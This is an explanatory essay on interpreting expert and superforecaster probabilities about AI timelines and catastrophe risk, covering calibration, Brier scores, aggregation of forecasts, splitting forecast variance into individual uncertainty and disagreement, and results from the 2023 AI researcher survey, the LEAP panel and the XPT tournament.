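# Using expert probabilities about AI timelines and risks when forecasters disagree

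## What an elicited probability is and how forecasts about AI are gathered

An elicited probability is a number that a person gives, when asked, for how likely they think an event is. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice of asking AI researchers for such numbers back to a poll of attendees at the Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, and counts twelve major surveys from 2006 onward. The usual questions are when machines will match human abilities and how likely AI is to cause a disaster. No formula or dataset settles either question, so governments and funders who need an answer often rely on what informed people say.

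Informed people disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Suppose an official must decide how much to spend on preventing one. A group of AI specialists puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while a group of generalists with an excellent forecasting record puts it at 2%. A programme that looks well worth its cost at 12% may look wasteful at 2%. These figures are invented, but gaps of that size are common.

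In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues for collecting the numbers anyway. He points out that people in policy debates already rely on forecasts, since they assume a risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large. A published set of probabilities gives them something specific to dispute, even if every number in it is wrong. Karger also concedes that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. What the official should do with 2% and 12% therefore depends on whether such numbers are informative about the world, how much the way of asking affected each one, and when it is better to set them aside.

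### Probability as a degree of belief

Some probabilities are proportions of a population, such as the chance that a randomly chosen adult smokes. Others are frequencies over a long run of repetitions, such as how often a coin lands heads. A 12% probability of an AI catastrophe this century can't be interpreted in either way, because the event isn't drawn from a population and won't be repeated.

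In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) compares these readings with personal (or subjective) probability, which depends on the event, the person assigning the number and the information that person has. Dawid gives the example of Barack Obama, who said days after the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden that it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was in the compound. Bin Laden was either there or not, and on the personal reading the 55% described what the president and his advisers knew. People who know different things can reasonably give different numbers for the same event.

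Betting makes the idea more precise. Someone whose degree of belief is 12% would regard 12 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Betting also shows why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* presents this argument under its traditional name, the Dutch book. Someone who gives 60% to an event and 60% to its not happening would pay 60 cents for a ticket on each side, $1.20 in all, and collect exactly $1 whatever happened. The laws of probability rule out that combination, but they don't determine which probability a forecaster should give the event, so a forecaster at 2% and 98% is as coherent as one at 12% and 88%.

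Bets are a limited way to find out what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out that a bet cannot elicit a probability for an event that nobody can verify. A bet on human extinction has a related problem, because nobody would be alive to be paid. Most researchers who want probabilities for distant or terrible events ask people to state them directly.

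### Calibration and the Brier score

If no AI catastrophe happens by 2100, that will not show whether 2% or 12% was the better forecast, because both forecasters thought a catastrophe unlikely. A catastrophe would not prove either forecast wrong, because only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% rules an outcome out. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) make the general point in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that an individual forecast can be compared with only one observation.

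A collection of forecasts is testable. A forecaster has good calibration when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. To check, one sorts the forecasts by the number stated and counts how often the events in each group occurred. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works through an example with 64 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
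|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

This forecaster does well in the middle and badly at the ends. Two of the eight supposedly impossible events took place.

Calibration alone does not identify an expert. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells the town nothing about any particular day. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) recalls a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra, which shows that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

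The Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster distinguishes events that happen from those that don't. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misreport their probabilities. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from saying "70%", compared with 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 from saying "100%" and 0.25 from saying "50%", so reporting the true belief gives the best expected score. Kolassa notes that the squaring is essential. If the score used absolute differences instead, the same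 forecaster would expect 0.42 from saying "70%" and only 0.30 from saying "100%", and would do better to exaggerate.

A score means little without something to compare it with. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the method with an example in which it rained on three of ten occasions. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain each time would have scored 0.21, and the actual forecasts scored about 0.095. (These figures use the modern scale. Brier's are twice as large because he added the errors for rain and for no rain.) It is also easier to score well on events that almost always or almost never happen, so two forecasters' Brier scores are comparable only if both answered similar questions.

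Forecasts of rare catastrophes are hard to evaluate by scoring. If no AI catastrophe occurs, the 2% forecast scores 0.0004 and the 12% forecast 0.0144, a difference that scores on one ordinary election question would outweigh. Fifty separate questions of the same kind would help, since a true rate of 2% implies about one event in fifty and a rate of 12% implies six, but no such set exists for AI catastrophes. Researchers can score forecasts on resolved questions, meaning those whose outcome is now known, about nearer and smaller matters. They must then judge how far skill on those questions carries over to catastrophes.

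### Summarising a group of forecasters

Suppose five people give 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 40% for the same catastrophe. The median, the middle answer, is 2%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 9.9%, and most of it comes from the 40% answer. Both are correct summaries, but a reader who sees only one can badly misjudge the group. It helps to also report the quartiles, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Here they are 1% and 6%, and about half of a group lies between them.

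Percentages also make large differences near 0 and 100 look small. These differences are easier to see in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, 99% is odds of 99, and 99.9% is odds of 999. The last two probabilities are less than one percentage point apart, but their odds differ by about a factor of ten. Probabilities of 0.1% and 1% are equally close in percentage points, but a planner would calculate ten times as many expected deaths from the higher figure.

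With dates and quantities there are two kinds of spread. Within-forecaster uncertainty is how spread out one person's own forecast distribution is. Between-forecaster disagreement is how far different people's central forecasts lie from one another. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, measured both in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. For some questions they asked each respondent for a central estimate, a low figure with a 10% chance that the truth would fall below it, and a high figure with a 10% chance that the truth would exceed it. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and mixed the curves together. The variance of the mixture (variance is the average squared distance from the mean) then splits into parts:

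total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose Ana expects a milestone in 2035 and Ben expects it in 2045, each with a standard deviation of ten years. Their average variance is ten squared, or 100. Their disagreement adds another 25, because each mean lies five years from the midpoint of 2040. The total variance is therefore 125, and 80% of it is uncertainty that Ana and Ben share. A planner should prepare for a wide range of dates whichever of them is better informed. If each standard deviation were only two years, the total would fall to 4 + 25 = 29, disagreement would make up 86% of it, and the plan would depend mostly on whom the planner believed.

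News reports often confuse each forecaster's uncertainty with the disagreement between forecasters. "A median forecast of 2045" may mean that each respondent named the year by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, and that the middle answer was 2045. This doesn't imply that anyone was confident about 2045. On a yes-or-no question, a person who says 2% has already expressed their uncertainty about the event in that number, so the only spread a reader can see is between people.

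### How researchers collect the numbers

The simplest method is a one-off mass survey. For the 2023 researcher survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers that October and published the results in a journal in October 2025. A survey of that size can show how opinion varies across a field, but most respondents spend little time on each question and never hear the others' reasons.

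Researchers who use a standing panel survey the same people repeatedly, so a change in the answers is more likely to come from people changing their minds than from a different set of respondents. The main example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since mid-2025. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters.

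In a forecasting tournament, participants compete to make the most accurate forecasts, and some organisers add debate. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another.

Delphi, a protocol from the RAND Corporation, also lets people respond to each other, but through a facilitator. The facilitator sends out a questionnaire, summarises the replies, sends the summary back for comment and asks again. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a version of it to choose research priorities rather than to forecast. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 completed the second round.

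Public platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold let anyone who signs up forecast on their questions, and the forecasts change as news arrives. Metaculus scores its users and combines their probabilities, while Manifold runs a market in which the price of a bet serves as the probability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a drawback of these platforms in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction. A platform needs a test that somebody can check, and "human-level AI" is not one, so question writers have to substitute something narrower. The substitute is usually easier for a machine to achieve, so the forecast dates are probably earlier.

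### Who answers, and what they know

Each project sets its own criteria for who counts as an expert on the future of AI, because no licence or examination settles it. Karger and colleagues recruited economists through their publications, conference talks and university departments, technical staff from companies that build or apply leading AI models, and policy researchers from US think tanks. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 (about 3%) finished the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited. The team adjusted for experience and region, but such adjustments can't show whether people willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts see AI differently from those who declined.

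AI researchers and company staff know what current systems can do and what obstacles remain to building better ones. They may also be unusually optimistic about the technology because they chose to work on it. Economists know more about how slowly firms adopt new machines, and policy researchers know more about how governments react. A forecast of catastrophe draws on all of this knowledge and on questions outside all these fields, such as how well a society withstands an attack.

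A superforecaster is someone who was highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. Most of those in the study by Karger and colleagues earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for a year in a 2010s tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did well on a public site, Good Judgment Open. The best performers in the IARPA tournament stayed accurate over several years, which luck would not explain. Superforecasters are skilled at turning scattered evidence into well-calibrated probabilities, but many of them know little about machine learning. AI specialists know the subject deeply but, as Sarma and colleagues observe, have no track record at predicting human-level AI. Superforecasters have no record on that question either, because it has never resolved.

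## What surveys and expert panels report, and how widely the answers spread

### AI researchers in 2023

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results of the 2023 researcher survey in 2025, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They had working email addresses for 18,459 of these people and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. Of those 18,459, 2,778 (15%) replied.

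A response rate of 15% is normal for a large survey of specialists, but the other 85% might hold different views. To limit that risk, the team told invitees only that the topic was the future of AI progress, so people had little chance to join or decline because of their opinions. The emails did link to earlier surveys, however, where recipients could find out more. The team also compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Most of the traits the team checked had no significant connection with people's answers about the future of AI. Only about one respondent in ten said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a cause to promote probably did not dominate the sample. These checks would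 still miss a difference in outlook between respondents and non-respondents with similar careers.

The best-known result is a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the 1,714 curves. The average curve reaches a 10% probability of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

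Individual curves differed widely, even though the sample was large enough to give the average a small margin of error. The date also depends heavily on wording, since a similar question about every occupation, rather than every task, produced a 50% date of 2116.

Grace and colleagues also asked how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run. Respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 9%. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least 10%.

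Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% put at least 5% on an extremely good one.

The 5% comes from a question that assumed HLMI would arrive, set no deadline, and gave extinction as only one example of an extremely bad outcome, so it is not researchers' estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. When the team asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, in three wordings, the medians were 5% or 10%.

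### LEAP's forecast for artificial general intelligence

Everyone in the 2023 survey answered once, for a flat fee. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding panel, LEAP, built around the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one of its first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

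The panel's most recent forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from its eighth survey, or "wave", which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

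LEAP asked panelists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members will agree that AGI exists, and what year they would expect that to happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80%. For the year, the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These answers don't mean that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050. The dates apply only to the futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, so each has to be multiplied by the 80%:

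| By | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Implied overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

On these figures the overall probability reaches 50% somewhere around 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

The right-hand column is approximate because the 80% and the 50% are medians of two separate sets of answers, and the expert in the middle of one set need not be in the middle of the other. Three invented forecasters show how far off the product can be:

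| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the forecasters' own overall probabilities is 24%. An exact figure requires multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

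LEAP's AGI is in most respects an easier target than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and may cost more than a human. Yet the panel's implied probability of about 40% by 2050 is lower than the 50% by 2047 that researchers gave for HLMI more than two years earlier. We can't conclude from this that opinion has moved towards later dates, because the two projects asked different people, combined the answers differently and used different wording (a majority of panelists might also be slow to agree that AGI exists).

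### The Technological Richter Scale

A date for AGI leaves open how much AI will change society. For that, LEAP uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver proposed in the 2024 book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale it is roughly logarithmic, so each level stands for several times the impact of the level below. It ranks the size of a technology's effect on society and does not indicate whether the effect is good. In the wave of April and May 2026, panelists divided 100% among the levels that AI might reach by 2040. These are their average answers:

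| Level | Meaning | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave AI a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040, and a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as the printing press. The public expected AI to matter less. Among people who had answered the same question in 2025, the average expected level was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public.

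Experts and superforecasters gave similar figures but may still disagree. The levels have examples but no units, so two people can both choose level 8 and imagine quite different economies. No dataset will record in 2040 which level AI has reached.

### Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, which at today's population would mean more than 800 million deaths. They did so separately for two descriptions of the world in 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

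| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when no scenario is specified. Both figures are closer to those in the slow column, as one would expect if most experts think rapid progress by 2030 is unlikely.

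Conditional forecasts help show what people disagree about. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI progress will be either slow or rapid. Two forecasters both put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 60%. Their overall probabilities are 2.8% and 6.8%, and they would converge as it became clear how fast AI was improving. Two other forecasters both give rapid progress a 25% chance, but one puts the risks at 2% and 10% and the other puts them at 0.2% and 1%. Their overall probabilities are 4% and 0.4%, and they would remain a factor of ten apart as news about AI capabilities came in, because they disagree about what capable AI would do.

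Panelists also gave the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put this at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share among experts was about two-thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. In their written explanations, those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the dangers that do not involve AI were substantial.

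The difference between 2% and 10% may overstate the risk that faster progress would itself add. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, describes the known problem that a conditional forecast estimates what the world will probably be like if something happens, while a policymaker usually wants to know what that thing would cause. A world with rapid AI progress might also have fiercer rivalry between states or weaker regulation, and some of the extra eight percentage points may come from those. An official who slowed AI down without changing anything else might therefore remove less than eight points of risk. The institute claims only that the scenarios partially identify the additional risk.

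In the same wave, the institute asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying each group's two probabilities, as before, gives an overall chance of roughly one in three by 2035. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

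LEAP's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, applied the same scenarios to possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert forecasts. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and experts expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 under slow progress and 500,000 under rapid progress. They expected US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress. They expected growth in advanced economies, which has averaged about 2% a year for two decades, to be 5% in 2050 under rapid progress. They expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in both scenarios.

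The experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% under rapid progress also expect rapid progress to bring large gains in health. Similarly, most respondents to the 2023 survey gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A forecaster's probability of catastrophe is therefore a poor guide to whether they think AI will do more good than harm.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

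On many LEAP questions about dates and quantities, panelists gave a central forecast and their 25th and 75th percentiles. To separate each panelist's uncertainty from disagreement among panelists, Murphy and colleagues fitted a distribution to each person's forecasts and then combined the distributions into a mixture. Karger and colleagues did the same in their survey on AI's economic effects. In LEAP's first three waves (June to November 2025), individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total spread and disagreement for 51%.

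In the earlier example, Ana and Ben would split the variance evenly between individual uncertainty and disagreement if their mean dates for the milestone were twenty years apart, such as 2030 and 2050. Each had a standard deviation of ten years, so their individual uncertainty contributes 100 to the variance. Each mean would lie ten years from the midpoint, so their disagreement would contribute another 100.

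Settling every disagreement would remove 51% of the variance but shrink the range of outcomes a planner must prepare for by less than a third. Variance is measured in squared units, so a 51% cut leaves the standard deviation about 70% as large as before.

LEAP asked experts what share of US working hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median central forecast was 18%, with a quarter of experts giving 9% or less and a quarter giving 30% or more. The typical expert's own range was about as wide as this spread, with a median low forecast of 9% and a median high forecast of 28%. The mixture of the experts' probability distributions had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. It would still have been about 16 points if all the experts had shared the same mean but kept their own uncertainty.

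Disagreement's share of the variance differed by question. It was 59% for the share of 2030 drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, and 47% for the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide that year. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variation across all questions, so disagreement played a larger part than among experts. All these figures depend partly on the curves that Murphy and colleagues fitted, because a low, a central and a high forecast show little about how likely someone thinks extreme outcomes are.

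Yes-or-no questions can't be split this way, but experts can disagree on them just as much. In 2025, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median estimate was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more. The odds at 81% are about ten times the odds at 30%.

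Panelists sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. One expert wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid AI progress over the next five. Another thought that progress over roughly the same period had been immense and could well lead to highly autonomous systems by 2030. Both had seen the same products and benchmark scores, so more information about the recent past would probably not have led them to agree.

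### How the choice of respondents changes the result

Experts differ so much that a panel's answer could depend on who sits on it. Murphy and colleagues checked for this by comparing the people who joined LEAP with their original invitation list. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they will do the most good, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of the list. Many members of that movement work on risks from AI. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of the list. When the team reweighted the answers to match the list more closely, the main results barely changed.

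That check covered forecasts about AI progress, science and adoption. Murphy and colleagues counted anyone whose work centres on AI safety or existential risk as having ties to effective altruism. These people may differ from other experts more about the chance of a catastrophe than about electricity use or drug sales, so the 2025 result may not hold for the 2026 catastrophe forecasts. Reweighting also uses the invitation list as its standard, and the institute's own staff chose who was on it.

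The large disagreements were within professions, and profession itself made little difference to the answers. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences, but the results don't support the common idea that economists are sceptical about AI while company employees are enthusiastic.

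Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the items that measured AI progress. Where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. But superforecasters expected drugs found with AI to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with 25% among experts.

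The choice of respondents has mattered far more for estimates of extinction risk. Grace and colleagues cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for people who study existential risk in general. The highest median is more than twelve times the lowest, but it comes from just 15 people and is therefore very uncertain.

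Forecasts also differ within a single profession. In the 2023 researcher survey, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than everyone else. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable AI gave a median of 9% for extinction or a similar disaster, while those who had thought little about them gave 5%. (Another breakdown in the paper shows a much wider gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second putting more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, but those shares are hard to reconcile with 38% for the whole sample.) Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking about a subject may improve a person's forecasts, or that people who are already worried may think about it more. Giving the most weight to those who have studied the question would be right in the first case but would exaggerate the risk in the second.

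The forecasts that attract the most attention come from the heads of AI companies, and Murphy and colleagues collected several. In December 2024 Elon Musk put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. LEAP's experts were far more cautious in the summer of 2025. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030, a figure Murphy and colleagues treat as the probability of that scenario. The gap is just as wide on risk. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts the experts' 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 with Amodei's 25%, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Company leaders'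 knowledge of systems their firms have not released may justify some of the difference. But they also raise money on the strength of their predictions, and they were not answering LEAP's questions.

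## Why forecasters can agree on extreme outcomes and differ on those in between

Forecasters who disagree widely about AI still give similar answers to some questions. For example, few expect AGI next month, and few expect it to take more than a thousand years. Whether these shared answers are more reliable than the rest of expert opinion depends on what makes an outcome extreme.

An outcome can be extreme in three ways. Its date can be very near or very distant, its effect can be very small or very large (from an accident that hurts nobody to human extinction), and its probability can be close to 0 or 1. The three are easy to confuse because an outcome like "human extinction from AI by 2030" is extreme in all of them, but agreement among forecasters needs a separate explanation in each case.

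### Near and distant dates

Suppose Carla, Dev and Erik each think that AGI has the same chance of arriving in any given year, as long as it has not arrived already. They disagree about how large that chance is, so Carla's median is 5 years from now, Dev's is 20 and Erik's is 60. For a forecaster whose median is m years, the probability that AGI is still missing halves every m years, which gives:

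probability of AGI within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

| Years from now | Carla (median 5) | Dev (median 20) | Erik (median 60) | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 3% | 1% | 12 points |
| 20 | 94% | 50% | 21% | 73 points |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 90% | 10 points |

All three curves start at 0%. They climb towards 100% because a constant yearly chance makes arrival certain in the end, so they can differ only in the middle. Carla may think existing methods need only more computing power, while Erik may be waiting for a discovery that nobody has made. Their similar figures for next year and for 200 years from now are not evidence that they understand AI in the same way.

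Forecasters will agree about distant dates only if they all think AGI will come eventually. A fourth forecaster who saw a 30% chance that AGI is impossible would have a curve that levels off at 70%. So if a group agrees about the year 2200, we learn little more than that few of its members see a substantial chance that AGI is impossible.

Real forecasts spread out in a similar way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the raw answers from the 2023 researcher survey. Some respondents gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years:

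| HLMI within | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The gap between the outer columns grows from 50 points to 71 and then 85 as the median approaches 50%. Researchers already disagreed a great deal at a horizon of ten years.

Answers about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, show how forecasters can split in the middle of the range. Adamczewski used the curve fitted to each person's answers to find their probability for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two big clusters, one near 0 and one near 1, so an average between them would describe hardly anybody's view. For 2500,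 most respondents were nearly certain that full automation would be possible by then, though a sizeable minority were not. The answers about HLMI never split so sharply.

### Percentage points and ratios

Carla and Erik seem to agree about the near future partly because the table uses percentages. Carla's probability of AGI in the first month is about 1.1% and Erik's is about 0.1%. The difference is one percentage point, but Carla's figure is twelve times Erik's. For the distant future, Erik gives a 10% chance that AGI still won't exist after 200 years, while Carla's curve implies about one in a trillion. These differ by a factor of roughly 100 billion.

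In XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risks, participants forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts as they stood on 31 October 2022:

| By | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 2 | 3.1 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 25 | 3.2 |
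| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 10 | 1.9 |

In percentage points, the two groups almost agree about 2030 and are far apart on 2050. In odds, they are equally far apart on both dates. The sudden disagreement in the middle of the century comes from the scale. (These groups were small, with about 30 superforecasters and no more than 15 experts.)

For the same reason, forecasts of quantities can look closer together than they are. Murphy and colleagues combined the LEAP experts' forecasts of what share of revenue from newly approved US drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI. The middle half of the combined distribution runs from 1.1% to 6.8% for 2027 and from 8.4% to 53.8% for 2040. The range widens from about 6 percentage points to 45, but in both years the upper figure is a little more than six times the lower one.

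Whether to compare forecasts by percentage points or by odds depends on the purpose. If two people disagree about the chance of a disaster, the difference in percentage points determines how many more deaths one expects than the other. The ratio of their odds measures how strong the evidence would have to be to move one of them to the other's view, because evidence multiplies a person's odds. By that measure, two people at 0.0001% and 0.02% are as far apart as two people at about 7% and 94%.

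The choice of scale can also reverse a finding. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that XPT's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. This holds in percentage points, where the gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction caused by AI grows from 0.02 points for 2030 to 2.6 points for 2100. As a ratio, however, the gap shrinks from about 200-fold for 2030 to 37-fold for 2050 and 8-fold for 2100.

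Analysts can overlook large differences in odds when they measure error in probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers in the 2023 researcher survey by minimising squared differences in probability. Adamczewski describes a respondent who gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The error is about ten percentage points, but the fitted odds are several hundred times the respondent's. Adamczewski judges more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor, although replacing the method hardly changed the survey's overall curve.

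### Very small probabilities and zeros

Half of XPT's superforecasters put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% or less. On an ordinary chart, their answers are bunched together near zero. Taking the base-10 logarithm of each answer spreads them out, because each step of 1 then represents a factor of ten. The highest superforecaster answer is about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero. Since no probability exceeds 1, that lowest answer must be about 1 in 100 billion or less.

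A range depends only on the highest and lowest answers, and one of those may have been careless. The distance between the quartiles is more reliable because it ignores the most extreme answers. On the logarithmic scale, a distance of 5 would mean that the upper quartile is 100,000 times the lower. Among superforecasters, this distance was wider for AI extinction by 2030 than by 2100, and the same was true, though less clearly, of nuclear extinction. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers for 2100 between one in a thousand and near-certainty, but their answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. The general public's answers were about equally spread out at every date.

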